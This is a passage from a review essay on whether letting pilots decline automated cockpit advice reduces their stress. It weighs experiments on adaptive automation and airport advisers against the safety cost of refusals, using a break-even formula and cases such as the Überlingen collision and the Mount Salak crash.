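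The cortisol averages suggest that the benefit of a veto depends on whether pilots expect blame for obeying bad advice as well as for refusing good advice. Pilots who must obey the aid, and so feel no control, but don't fear judgement resemble the group at 0.32. Giving them a choice that exposes them to blame would move them to 0.35, which is no improvement. Pilots who expect blame either way would start at 0.92, and gaining control would move them to 0.35. These averages come from speeches and mental arithmetic, so they can't predict a pilot's cortisol. An airline could help by promising not to punish a reasonable refusal that turns out badly.

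Some pilots may be relieved to hand the decision over. The King Air crew over Colorado could have taken back control from their emergency landing system and chose not to. Handing over a decision is still a choice if the pilot can take it back later, so a pilot can feel this relief and still have a veto. That relief is less likely when the pilot must answer every proposal, because the pilot then has to keep deciding. The third premise is therefore more likely to hold for an aid whose advice pilots can ignore or quickly accept.

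### Startle, surprise and lasting stress

An emergency can cause startle, surprise and acute stress in pilots, and the freedom to refuse a decision aid can't help with all three. Startle is an automatic reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise is a reaction to something that conflicts with what a person expected, including the absence of an expected event. Either can lead to acute stress, which may last as long as the threat does.

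*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that the startle reflex begins about 14 milliseconds after the event. Simple movements are impaired for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, while information processing may be impaired for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise has no such fixed timing, and it lasts longer when the pilot has to revise more of what they believed about the situation.

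A 20-second countdown that began with the bang of a failing engine could therefore run out while the pilot was still thinking poorly. Management by consent would avoid this. In those seconds, the pilot first needs to keep the aircraft under control, and choosing an airport does not help with that.

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested startle and surprise separately. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew alone in a moving simulator through eight scenarios, including a lightning strike, a cargo shift and a blank flight display. While flying, they listened to numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly, but surprise was not significantly linked to response speed. The number task covered only the first 28 seconds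 after each event, so it may have missed the effects of a surprise that took minutes to resolve.

A surprised pilot needs an explanation of what has happened, which is cognitive control in Averill's terms. A veto is more likely to help later, when the pilot understands the failure and faces a decision that will affect the rest of the flight. A veto may also help some pilots more than others. Chen (2025), in *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, analysed data from 89 airline pilots and found that those more prone to anxiety reported more stress after startling and surprising events. Flight hours had no significant effect, so experience may not make up for a design that leaves pilots feeling powerless.

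### Less work, better information and more control

A decision aid could lower stress by reducing the pilot's work, providing better information or giving the pilot more control. One aid can do all three. A tablet that collects weather reports saves work, shows why one airport is safer than another, and leaves the choice to the captain. If the captain is calmer with it, any of the three could be the reason.

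*Sense of control buffers against stress* offers some evidence that feeling in control affects stress separately from a task's difficulty. People tried to stop a spinning wheel on a target and rated their control, their stress and the task's difficulty from 0 to 100. Among people who found the task equally difficult, those who felt 10 points more in control tended to report less stress, by about 1 point in a group of 473 and 3 points in a group of 201. In the second study, some people played an easily controlled version and others watched calming videos before they all faced a new task, such as preparing a speech. Stress rose by about 13 points among the players and 21 among the viewers. However, the players had also just had a run of successes, which could have lifted their mood without any sense of control.

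Information may matter more than control. In *Effects of Perceived Control and Cognitive Coping on Endocrine Stress Responses*, 40 healthy people received a drug that triggers the release of stress hormones. Preparing them for the experience and helping them cope reduced their cortisol response, and adding a sense of control did not reduce it further. A sense of control alone also reduced the response, but less robustly. If the same is true in a cockpit, an aid that explains its advice and lets pilots refuse it might reduce stress mostly through the explanation.

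Researchers could isolate the effect of control by adapting the method that Meier and colleagues used with shocks. *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans* took this method from animal research. Two pilots in separate simulators would face the same engine failure, with the same list of airports, the same explanations and the same time to read them. Both would say which airport they preferred, so that both had to choose. One would then fly to the airport they preferred, and the other would have to fly to that same airport, whatever their own preference. Workload, information and the landing would be the same, as far as possible. The researchers would also need to tell both pilots the same thing about who would review the flight, because fear of blame could hide a benefit of control.

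Testing whether a veto reduces stress even when pilots don't use it requires a slightly different experiment. Two groups of pilots would receive the same, clearly good recommendation, but only one group would be free to decline it. Nearly all the pilots in that group would probably accept, so the two groups' flights would be almost identical. The researchers should still include the few who declined, because leaving them out would make the group with a veto look more content than it was.

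Researchers should ask about helplessness and anxiety separately, since control affected only helplessness in the experiment with shocks. They should also test everyone at the same time of day, because cortisol varies over the day, and take a sample about 20 minutes after the emergency, when Liu and colleagues found the highest levels. Finding enough pilots may be the hardest part. Meier and colleagues calculated that they needed 179 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between their groups, and most simulator experiments have only a few dozen.

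## What has been measured about stress and workload

Researchers have measured pilots' workload far more often than their stress, and they have seldom varied whether pilots could decline an aid. In the closest experiment, US Army researchers had the same pilots work with automation they could turn down and automation they could not. Having the choice helped the pilots keep track of what the automation was doing, but it did not measurably lower their workload. It is harder to say whether it lowered their stress, because the usual measures of stress respond to several things at once.

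### What the instruments respond to

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a widely used questionnaire in which pilots rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. Researchers usually average the six ratings, but only frustration comes close to measuring stress. If the freedom to decline cut a pilot's frustration by 12 points and changed nothing else, the average would fall by 2 points, which a small study would probably miss. If having to choose also added 12 points of mental demand, the average would not change.

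The NASA-TLX takes too long to fill in during a flight, so pilots answer from memory afterwards. With the quicker Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), pilots rate their workload with a single number whenever prompted. These ratings show changes in workload within a flight but not whether pilots felt threatened or helpless, so researchers have to ask about those feelings separately.

Heart sensors don't interrupt the pilot. In a relaxed person, the time between heartbeats usually varies more from one beat to the next, and one common measure of this variation is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

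RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between neighbouring intervals)

If four intervals between heartbeats last 800, 830, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the differences are 30, 20 and 40. Their squares average 967, and the square root of that is about 31 milliseconds. Mental effort and stress both tend to lower this figure, so a low reading doesn't show which of them the pilot was experiencing. *Mayday, Mayday!* (Troyer, Hagl and Jakobi, 2025) lists fatigue, age, fitness, smoking and noise as other influences. Breathing also affects the figure, and it changes when two pilots talk about where to land.

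Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light and in surprise. According to *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025), surprise also tends to slow the heart, whereas startle speeds it up, and both increase the skin's electrical conductance. A pilot who hears a bang and then sees an unexpected warning could show both heart responses within seconds, and an average over the whole flight might hide them. A strong bodily response does not always mean worse performance. Chen (2026) cites experiments in which unexpected events in flight raised heart rate and widened pupils, but startle had mixed effects on performance, and some researchers found an improvement under high mental load.

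Cortisol rises and falls slowly, so a sample taken after landing would reflect the engine failure, the choice of airport and the approach together. It could show that one group of pilots had a harder flight than another, but not which part was harder. Neither the Army researchers nor DLR's measured cortisol.

### Twenty-four Army pilots and a machine that took over tasks

In the 2025 Army experiment, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, do four tasks at once on a desktop computer. The pilots pressed a button when a light came on, set radio frequencies when they heard their callsign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level. This simplified test battery imitates the demands of a cockpit, but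 the pilots did not have to land an aircraft and had nothing to fear if they did badly.

The automation could take over any of the four tasks. The researchers set it to score about 80 percent (85 percent on the joystick task), slightly better than a novice, so that handing everything over would not always be the best choice. A program estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks under way, without using any signal from the pilot's body. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the program picked the task whose removal should help most, and when it fell below a lower threshold, the program picked a task to give back.

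In the voluntary version, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest handing a task over or green to suggest taking one back, and the pilot decided whether to do so, which is called management by consent. In the forced version, the system made these changes itself, and the pilot could not refuse or start one. This is stricter than management by exception, which lets the pilot object.

The researchers also varied how much the screen showed about the automation. In half of the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. It also gave pilots some control over how the automation made its decisions. In the other half, they saw only the switches. Each pilot spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations, in an order that varied between pilots. From time to time the screen froze and the pilots answered questions about what was going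 on.

| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| ISA workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Widening of the pupils compared with rest | 10.0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Efficiency at doing several tasks at once (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
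| Questions on the current state, such as which lights are on (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Questions on understanding (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Questions on what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Viewing time spent on the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Voluntary handover most clearly improved understanding, raising scores by 0.15 without the panel and by 0.25 with it (p < 0.001). One of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Pilots who had pressed the switch had an advantage in answering it, so part of the gain may come from remembering their own actions. That memory would still be useful in a cockpit, where crews have lost track of what the automation was doing. But pilots were worse at reporting the current state of the screen when they had the choice (p = 0.020), perhaps because answering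 suggestions took their eyes off the tasks. Vogl and colleagues give this drawback much less emphasis than the gain in understanding.

Voluntary handover scored higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.002), but the pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. The only single measure that did was how much they looked at the fuel task while the automation was running it. They looked less when they had handed it over themselves, which the researchers interpret as a sign of trust. Another possible explanation is that pilots who chose the handover already knew the automation was managing the fuel, so they didn't need to look to find out. The automation scored only about 80 percent, so it isn't clear that looking away from it was wise.

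Workload hardly differed between voluntary and forced handover. With the sessions with and without the panel taken together, there was no significant difference in the combined workload measure (p = 0.205), the NASA-TLX (p = 0.490) or the heart measure (p = 0.479). The average NASA-TLX rating was 60.8 out of 100 with voluntary handover and 61.6 with forced handover. Pilots' ratings during the task were slightly lower when they had the choice, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.206). With 24 pilots, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

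One of the ten measures that the researchers grouped under workload did improve much more clearly when handover was voluntary. Without the panel, pilots scored 62 on the radio task when handover was voluntary and 48 when it was not. With the panel, they scored 77 and 41. The researchers treat a low score as a sign of high workload, but it could equally mean that pilots lose track of a radio exchange when a machine takes it over or hands it back without warning.

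### The combination of choice and explanation

The combined workload measure did show an interaction (p = 0.006): the effect of having a choice depended on whether the panel was there. In the researchers' detailed comparison, workload was higher when pilots had both the panel and the choice than in the other three combinations. This is plausible, because the panel adds a graph to read and a setting to consider while four tasks are running. Without it, a pilot answers a suggestion by noticing a coloured switch and pressing it or leaving it alone.

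Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handover without the panel was the best combination, because it gave pilots lower workload, better situation awareness and more trust. They rank forced handover with the panel as the worst. For Army aircraft, they recommend voluntary handover without the panel as the default, with explanations available on request and forced takeovers kept for emergencies.

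The study's averages support the case for voluntary handover more than the case against the panel. Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly with the panel: efficiency at doing several tasks at once and the score for watching the lights. Both were better with the panel, which by the researchers' scoring means lower workload, yet the text describes the panel as damaging them. The pilots also did much better with the panel on questions about what would come next, but the text again credits the plainer screen. Their pupils widened less with the panel, which would usually mean less effort, but this difference was not significant, and the panel changed the brightness of the screen, which also affects pupil size.

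The statistical method may explain part of the conflict. The researchers first used principal component analysis to condense the ten workload measures into seven composite scores. The direction of such a score is arbitrary, so a higher value need not mean more workload. No individual workload measure showed a significant interaction. The study's conclusion also describes workload as elevated when handover was forced and the panel was on, but the detailed comparison shows lower workload in that condition than when handover was voluntary and the panel was on. Hiding explanations from pilots on this evidence would be unwise. The finding that choice improves understanding is better supported, because the averages and the statistical tests agree.

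These results may not carry over to an airport adviser, because the Army's automation took over tasks instead of giving advice. A pilot who refused it had to do the task, whereas a captain who declines the first airport on a list only has to pick another. The workload model estimated a slightly higher average load for pilots under voluntary handover, but the difference was not significant. The experiment provides even less evidence about stress. The researchers collected frustration ratings as part of the NASA-TLX but reported only the average of its six scales, and they didn't ask the pilots whether they felt anxious or helpless.

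In a companion study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty aviators the same kind of test battery. The pilots could switch the automation on themselves or follow a prompt to do so. When they used automation 10 percent more, their task scores rose by about one point, but their perceived workload did not fall (p = 0.957). This may be because they spent the effort they saved on watching the automation or doing the remaining tasks better.

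The same pilots followed prompts more often when their workload was higher, much as the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey were more willing to let automation go ahead when they were busy. Pilots may scrutinize optional prompts less when they are busy, although the pilots given prompts may also have been right to accept the help. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it, so a trust questionnaire would be a poor guide to whether pilots will decline prompts.

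### Choosing the level of automation under noise

Psychologists have studied the choice of automation more directly outside aviation, using noise to cause stress. In a 2011 experiment, 60 people trained for four hours to run a highly automated simulated industrial process, then ran it for another four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise. The researchers recorded performance, physiological signs and the participants' own ratings.

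Everyone could set the level of automation, but in different ways. With free choice, people changed it whenever they liked. With prompted choice, the system reminded them to consider a change. With forced choice, they had to decide on the level when the system required a decision. "Forced" meant that the machine decided in the Army study, but here the person always decided.

All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Forced choice worked slightly better than the other two. Because every group had a choice, the experiment can't show whether having a choice helped. More automation means less work, so the same increase might have helped just as much if the machine had imposed it.

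If choosing were itself a heavy burden, the people who were forced to keep choosing should have done worst. They did slightly better, perhaps because people otherwise leave their settings alone. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combines five experiments in which a total of 154 people could choose from up to six levels of automation. About 95 percent had a favourite level that they used more than half the time, usually one in the middle of the range. Most switched rarely, and then by a small step.

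A smaller experiment on the same simulation measured anxiety. Some of its 36 participants set the level of automation themselves. For others, the machine changed the level when particular events occurred, and for the rest, according to how well they were performing. No group clearly performed best. People who set their own level managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

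Only one of the two groups with a machine in charge was more anxious than the people who chose for themselves, which suggests that losing control is not enough to make people anxious. When a machine steps in because you are doing badly, the intervention is also a kind of judgement on you, and Dickerson and Kemeny found larger rises in cortisol when people lacked control and others could judge them. This explanation is tentative, because the anxiety comparison had only about a dozen people in each group. It would fit the British fighter mission in which the computer took on more tasks and gave the reason as "Reduced pilot capacity".

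The evidence that a rarely used choice helps people feel in control is better than the evidence that it helps them feel calm. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024), in *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design*, ran the same online experiment with 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers. Some participants had automation that only analysed information, some had automation that also helped them decide, and the rest could switch between the two. Those who could switch seldom did, but having the option could increase their sense of autonomy, and they were highly satisfied. Their performance and workload were no worse.

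This supports the first premise of the stress argument, that freedom makes people feel more in control, and the participants were professionals who do safety-critical work. But the researchers measured satisfaction, not stress, and an online task involves none of the danger that makes an emergency stressful.

Having a choice can also worsen performance. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people had to detect targets by sight and by ear. Some could choose among four levels of automation, while others worked at a level fixed in advance. Those with the fixed level performed better. People with better control of their attention tended to prefer less automation. A pilot who struggles to divide attention may therefore want more help in an emergency but have less attention to spare for choosing it.

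### DLR's heart-rate study

Most trials of cockpit assistants compare flying with the assistant to flying without it. These trials can show whether the assistant lowers stress by saving work or improving information, but not whether the freedom to decline it affects stress.

Troyer and colleagues made this kind of comparison with IPAS, DLR's AI-based adviser for choosing an airport. Eight male professional pilots flew in pairs in a simple simulator, wearing chest-strap heart sensors. The crews faced an engine failure and a fuel leak, first without the adviser and then with it. Each flight lasted about 13 minutes. The pilots dealt with the failure, worked through FOR-DEC and chose an airport, but did not land.

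During FOR-DEC, the average RMSSD of the pilot flying was 28.2 milliseconds with the adviser and 28.3 without it (p = 0.89). These figures do not rule out an effect, because two other influences could have cancelled out or hidden a real effect in either direction. Every pilot used the adviser second, after already meeting both emergencies, and familiarity could have made those flights calmer. The pilots were also new to the adviser, which could have made the flights harder.

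The heart readings did not match the pilots' own workload ratings either. Across the flights, the correlation between RMSSD and rated workload was 0.13 just after the emergency and 0.29 after FOR-DEC. Neither was significant, and both were positive, although the researchers had expected negative correlations. The pilots found the flights fairly easy, with an average ISA rating of 2.55 on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 5, so there was little variation for the sensors to detect.

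RMSSD did change between the phases of the flight. It averaged 32.3 milliseconds at the start and 31.1 during the emergency, then fell to 28.3 during FOR-DEC. The drop from the emergency to FOR-DEC was significant, although the researchers had expected the lowest reading during the emergency itself. Choosing where to land may have been the more demanding part, which would make it a sensible place for an adviser to help. But the pilots also talked more during FOR-DEC and had been told to carry it out thoroughly, which could also explain the drop. RMSSD was still only 29.0 in the break afterwards, when nothing was at stake, so it is hard to treat it as a gauge of stress.

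### An assistant meant to calm the pilot

FOCUS, the French assistant that pulses the cockpit lights to slow a pilot's breathing, is unusual because its designers set out to reduce stress. *FOCUS*, by Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, describes a 2024 test of a prototype with five professional pilots, each flying alone in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots also wore a wrist device that imitated a calm heartbeat at 60 beats per minute. The prototype also tracked their gaze and drew a coloured box around any flight reading they had neglected.

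All five pilots flew an approach during which lightning struck the aircraft with a flash and a bang, and the automation disconnected. They rated their startle at 7.0 out of 10 and their surprise at 7.6. Three also flew a take-off in which the cargo slipped and pitched the nose up, which they found milder. The prototype could not yet detect startle, so an experimenter switched on the support by hand.

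The pilots had little attention to spare for the aids meant to calm them. Some found the breathing light hard to follow while they dealt with the failures, and one began to adapt to it only in the last cycle. No one noticed the pulse on the wrist, though it may work without the wearer's attention. The coloured boxes were more popular, and one pilot who had missed a change of speed was glad of the reminder. But the gaze tracker sometimes failed to detect that a pilot had looked at an instrument, so the red box stayed on the screen.

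FOCUS could in principle lower stress in two ways, by calming the body directly with a breathing light and by giving the pilot better information. This trial could not show whether it does either, because no one flew the same events without the assistant. Sensors recorded signs of stress, but only to confirm that the events had startled or surprised the pilots. A later trial would also need a measure other than heart-rate variability to judge the breathing light, because taking one breath every ten seconds changes the heart's rhythm whether or not the pilot feels calmer.

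Pilots in the trial could cancel the support through a tablet by the side window, which Duchevet and colleagues describe as giving them full control. One pilot watched the tablet at the start of the exercise but stopped once the support began. The others never looked at it because they were busy with the emergency. Being able to cancel the support on a screen they don't look at is unlikely to make pilots feel in control, and a pilot distracted by a persistent red box would have had to stop flying to use the tablet.

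### Trials still without published results

The European JARVIS project has tested a broader assistant, AIR-DA, built by Collins Aerospace with Boeing. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes trials with 21 commercial pilots between 29 September and 30 October 2025. During taxiing and take-off, the assistant followed the radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances. During cruise, it supported the pilots' awareness and decisions, and it later helped them prepare for landing. The pilots flew each situation once with the assistant and once without.

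The researchers tracked the pilots' gaze and recorded their decisions, workload and situation awareness, then asked how much they trusted the system. DLR (2025), which ran the trials in its simulator, also wanted to know how much pilots must understand about the artificial intelligence before they trust it. The team was still analysing the data when CORDIS described the work. The results could show whether the assistant saves effort or improves awareness, either of which might lower stress, but they won't show whether the freedom to refuse it has an effect of its own.

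Other trials have the same limitation. In July 2025, DLR tested a display for dividing tasks between the pilot and the automation at different levels. This is closer to the question of control, but changing the level also changes the amount of work. DLR initially reported only that a display crews can use flexibly may provide valuable support. DLR's *DARWIN* describes a European project for flying with smaller crews and gives the project's own assessment that flight trials confirmed its digital co-pilot can reduce workload, improve situation awareness and support these crews safely.

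FlightGlobal reports that 24 students at the US Air Force's test pilot school flew a Learjet 25 business jet with and without an AI assistant developed with Stanford University. The researchers wanted to see how the assistant affected the way the students handled workload, made decisions and diagnosed ambiguous failures. They used a simulator for the rarer and more dangerous failures. No results were available when FlightGlobal wrote about the trial. Mistakes in a real aircraft have consequences that the Army's test battery lacked, but this trial also compares having help with not having it.

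### A direct test

A direct test would give two groups of pilots the same ranked list of airports after an engine failure, but require only one group to accept the first airport. Both groups would confirm their destination by pressing the same key once, so that the freedom to decline would not add work, as it may have in the Army study.

The pilots would need to learn the rule and try it out before the flight. The key should be among the controls they already use, given what happened to the tablet in the FOCUS trial. Each pilot should face the emergency only once. If the same pilots flew under both rules, they would need different emergencies of similar difficulty, and half would have to start with the binding rule to avoid the problem DLR had with its fixed order.

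The average NASA-TLX rating would be a poor measure of the result. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 × (s/d)² pilots, where s is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the ratings and d is the difference that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting. In the Army study, s was about 9.5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference would take 58 pilots in each group. Detecting the 2-point fall from the earlier example, in which frustration alone drops by 12 points, would take 361 in each group.

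Direct questions about frustration, anxiety, helplessness and control would therefore be a better main measure. Researchers could pause the simulator to ask these questions, as Army researchers did to measure situation awareness, once when the list appears and again after the crew confirms an airport. They could take heart readings during short periods without talking, before the failure and after the choice.

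The advice should also differ between flights. On some flights, the first airport would be one that almost any pilot would choose, so pilots would not use the veto. On others, it would be safe but unattractive, for instance because the crew had just heard of a long queue there. If pilots under the binding rule felt more helpless or anxious only on the flights with the unattractive airport, then the freedom to decline would reduce stress mainly when pilots disagree with the advice. A test that used only advice pilots would accept anyway would miss this effect.

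## The safety cost of refusing good advice and of having no veto

The freedom to decline advice affects safety, whether or not it reduces a pilot's stress. It lets a crew reject bad advice, but also lets them reject good advice by mistake. The balance depends on how often the advice is wrong, how well pilots can tell, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It often favours letting pilots decline a ranked list of airports, but usually not a collision warning that leaves them half a minute to act.

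### A break-even rule

Five quantities are enough to compare an aid that pilots may decline with the same aid when they must follow it:

- q is the chance that a piece of advice is wrong.
- a is the chance that a pilot declines advice that is wrong.
- b is the chance that a pilot declines advice that is right.
- L₁ is the loss from following wrong advice.
- L₂ is the loss from declining right advice.

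A crew that must obey loses only when the advice is wrong. A crew that may decline avoids some of those losses but adds others:

average loss if advice is binding = qL₁

average loss if pilots may decline = q(1 − a)L₁ + (1 − q)bL₂

Freedom to decline is therefore safer when:

q × a × L₁ > (1 − q) × b × L₂

The left side is the harm that refusals prevent, and the right side is the harm they cause.

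Suppose 2 percent of recommendations are wrong (q = 0.02), pilots decline half of those (a = 0.5), and following a wrong recommendation does as much harm as declining a right one. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong, and pilots avoid 100 mistakes by declining half of them. If they also decline 1 percent of the 9,800 right ones (b = 0.01), they make 98 mistakes, so letting them decline is slightly safer than binding advice. If they decline 5 percent (b = 0.05), they make 490 mistakes, and binding advice is much safer. Pilots in the second case are still ten times as likely to decline a wrong recommendation as a right one, but they make more mistakes than they avoid because there are 49 times as many right recommendations.

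The rule assumes that declining wrong advice causes no loss, which is true only if the pilot always finds a good alternative in time. A pilot may rightly reject the first airport but then pick another bad one, or burn fuel while deciding. If declining wrong advice leads on average to half the loss of following it, the left side of the rule is halved, and binding advice is safer even when b is only 0.01.

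The two losses are also rarely equal. When two airports are almost equally good, declining the better one reduces safety only slightly. If L₂ is a tenth of L₁, the pilots in the example could decline about 10 percent of correct recommendations before the freedom to decline became more dangerous than having no veto.

The airport experiments give a rough idea of the real values of a and b. The pilots in Sadler and colleagues' study went against 5 to 27 percent of recommendations. The program had recommended the options it rated best, so by its own standard b was well above 1 percent. After Hamburg closed, only two of the eight pilots with recommendations rejected the flawed one because of traffic, which would put a at about 0.25. These figures come from different aids and small groups, so they can't settle the question for either aid.

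### Collision-avoidance orders

The rule gives a clearer answer for TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. TCAS equipment exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them will come too close. If so, the crew first hear "traffic, traffic", then an order such as "climb, climb", and a display shows how fast to climb or descend. The order is officially called a resolution advisory, but it is less optional than that name suggests. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) explains that the orders are only vertical because the system's horizontal data are too noisy.

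When both aircraft have TCAS, the computers coordinate their orders so that one crew climbs and the other descends. On 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet near the Canary Islands when both crews received alerts. According to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026), the Airbus descended 500 feet, the Boeing climbed 400 feet, and both continued safely.

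TCAS calculations allow a pilot 5 seconds to start responding to a first order and 2.5 seconds if the order changes, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025). This leaves almost no time to weigh the advice. A refusal also endangers the other aircraft, because its crew are manoeuvring in the expectation that this one will move the opposite way. Pilots must therefore obey at once, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) by FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator. They may refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft. American practice also lets a crew refuse if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it.

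### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The times in the table come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators.

| Seconds after the first alert | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
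| 7 | | The controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 14 | "Descend, descend"; the crew obey | The crew start to descend; "climb, climb" |
| 21 | Descending | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 28 | "Increase descent"; the crew obey | Descending |
| 42 | Descending | "Increase climb"; the crew keep descending |
| 50 | Collision | Collision |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the order to climb three seconds after it sounded, and the instructor in command had answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying then pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was approaching from the left.

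The BFU lists the descent against the TCAS order as an immediate cause, alongside the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. The investigators also found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had 36 seconds to obey the order but no clear rule about which instruction took priority. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' view that the design of TCAS allows only one response to an order, which is to follow it. A firm rule to that effect would have settled which instruction to follow, a question the Tupolev's crew were still discussing as they descended.

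### How often crews follow the orders

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, analysed a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 first orders, about one for every 7,000 hours. The researchers examined the 1,176 orders that lasted at least 8 seconds, though for 144 of these the radar data did not show the required climb or descent rate.

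By a strict method, crews had followed 38 percent of the orders correctly after 8 seconds. This method can count a correct response as a failure, because a pilot who takes the permitted 5 seconds to react and then accelerates as expected needs another 3.1 seconds to go from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, and longer if the aircraft was climbing. A second method allows for this and gives 55 percent. In another 31 percent of cases, the aircraft moved in the right direction but too slowly or too little. In the rest, crews did not respond, moved the wrong way or overdid the manoeuvre.

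Crews did worst when told to climb or descend. By either method, they correctly followed at most 33 percent of these orders. Airline pilots did better than cargo, business and military pilots. The researchers found that following the orders increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, so the poor responses matter. The data are from 2020 or earlier, but the second method is now in wider use. The airline association IATA has built it into a platform where airlines compare their own flight data, which are more precise than radar data.

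These percentages are not refusal rates, because radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, and a pilot who responds weakly has not refused. Deliberate refusals could be much rarer and still do more harm than good. If pilots declined 5 percent of right orders and half of wrong ones, and declining a right order did as much harm as obeying a wrong one, more than 9 percent of orders would have to be wrong for a veto to improve safety. An order is "wrong" here if obeying it brings the aircraft closer together.

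Pilots often receive unnecessary orders. About 65 percent of the orders in the European data told crews to level off. TCAS typically gives this order when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude, with another aircraft at the next level. The crew may have been about to level off anyway. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* cites an older study in which 23 percent of responses were in the wrong direction, and attributes such behaviour to frequent false alarms combined with pilots' other aims. A pilot who ignores an unnecessary order and comes to no harm may be more likely to ignore a necessary one later.

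Some crews fly without the orders, probably by accident. In a two-week sample, 0.6 percent of airline flights spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no orders. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected the wrong setting.

Training also has gaps. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers orders to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30 percent of the time. Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot, which its *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents as a remedy for poor compliance. 50 Sky Shades reports that Airbus did this partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. On the A380 and A350, the aircraft now carries out the order if the pilots do nothing, though they can still disconnect the autopilot.

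### A terrain warning that the captain switched off

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 left Jakarta on a demonstration flight for potential customers and flew into Mount Salak, hidden by cloud. All 45 people on board died. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the terrain warning system had sounded 38 seconds before impact, first with "terrain ahead, pull up" and then six times with "avoid terrain". The captain assumed the terrain database was faulty and switched the system off. Simulations showed the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if the crew had pulled up within 24 seconds of the first warning.

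This is underreliance, though the excuse was plausible because terrain databases do contain errors. The captain could not see the ground, did not know how high the surrounding terrain was, and was talking to a guest in the cockpit, so he had no better information than the warning system. Pulling up for a false alarm would have taken a little time and perhaps embarrassed him in front of the customers.

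Even an unreliable warning is worth obeying when the losses are this unequal. Suppose nine out of ten warnings are false, pilots correctly ignore half of the false ones, and ignoring a true warning is 1,000 times as harmful as obeying a false one. Letting pilots decline warnings is then safer only if they ignore fewer than about one in 200 true ones. Airlines therefore train crews, at least in cloud or darkness, to pull up first and then look for an explanation.

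### Hard and soft limits

Some flight computers also restrict what pilots can do with the controls. They keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. A hard limit stops the aircraft at the edge of this range however far the pilot moves the control. An Airbus airliner in normal operation will not bank beyond 67 degrees, and its wing will not reach the stalling angle. A soft limit makes the control resist, but the pilot can overpower it. On a Boeing 777, the wheel pushes back when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees.

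A pilot can exceed a soft limit, perhaps to avoid a collision. A hard limit lets the pilot pull the controls fully back without worrying about a stall, which saves time when a mountain is ahead. It also protects crews from their own confusion, as the loss of Air France flight 447 suggests.

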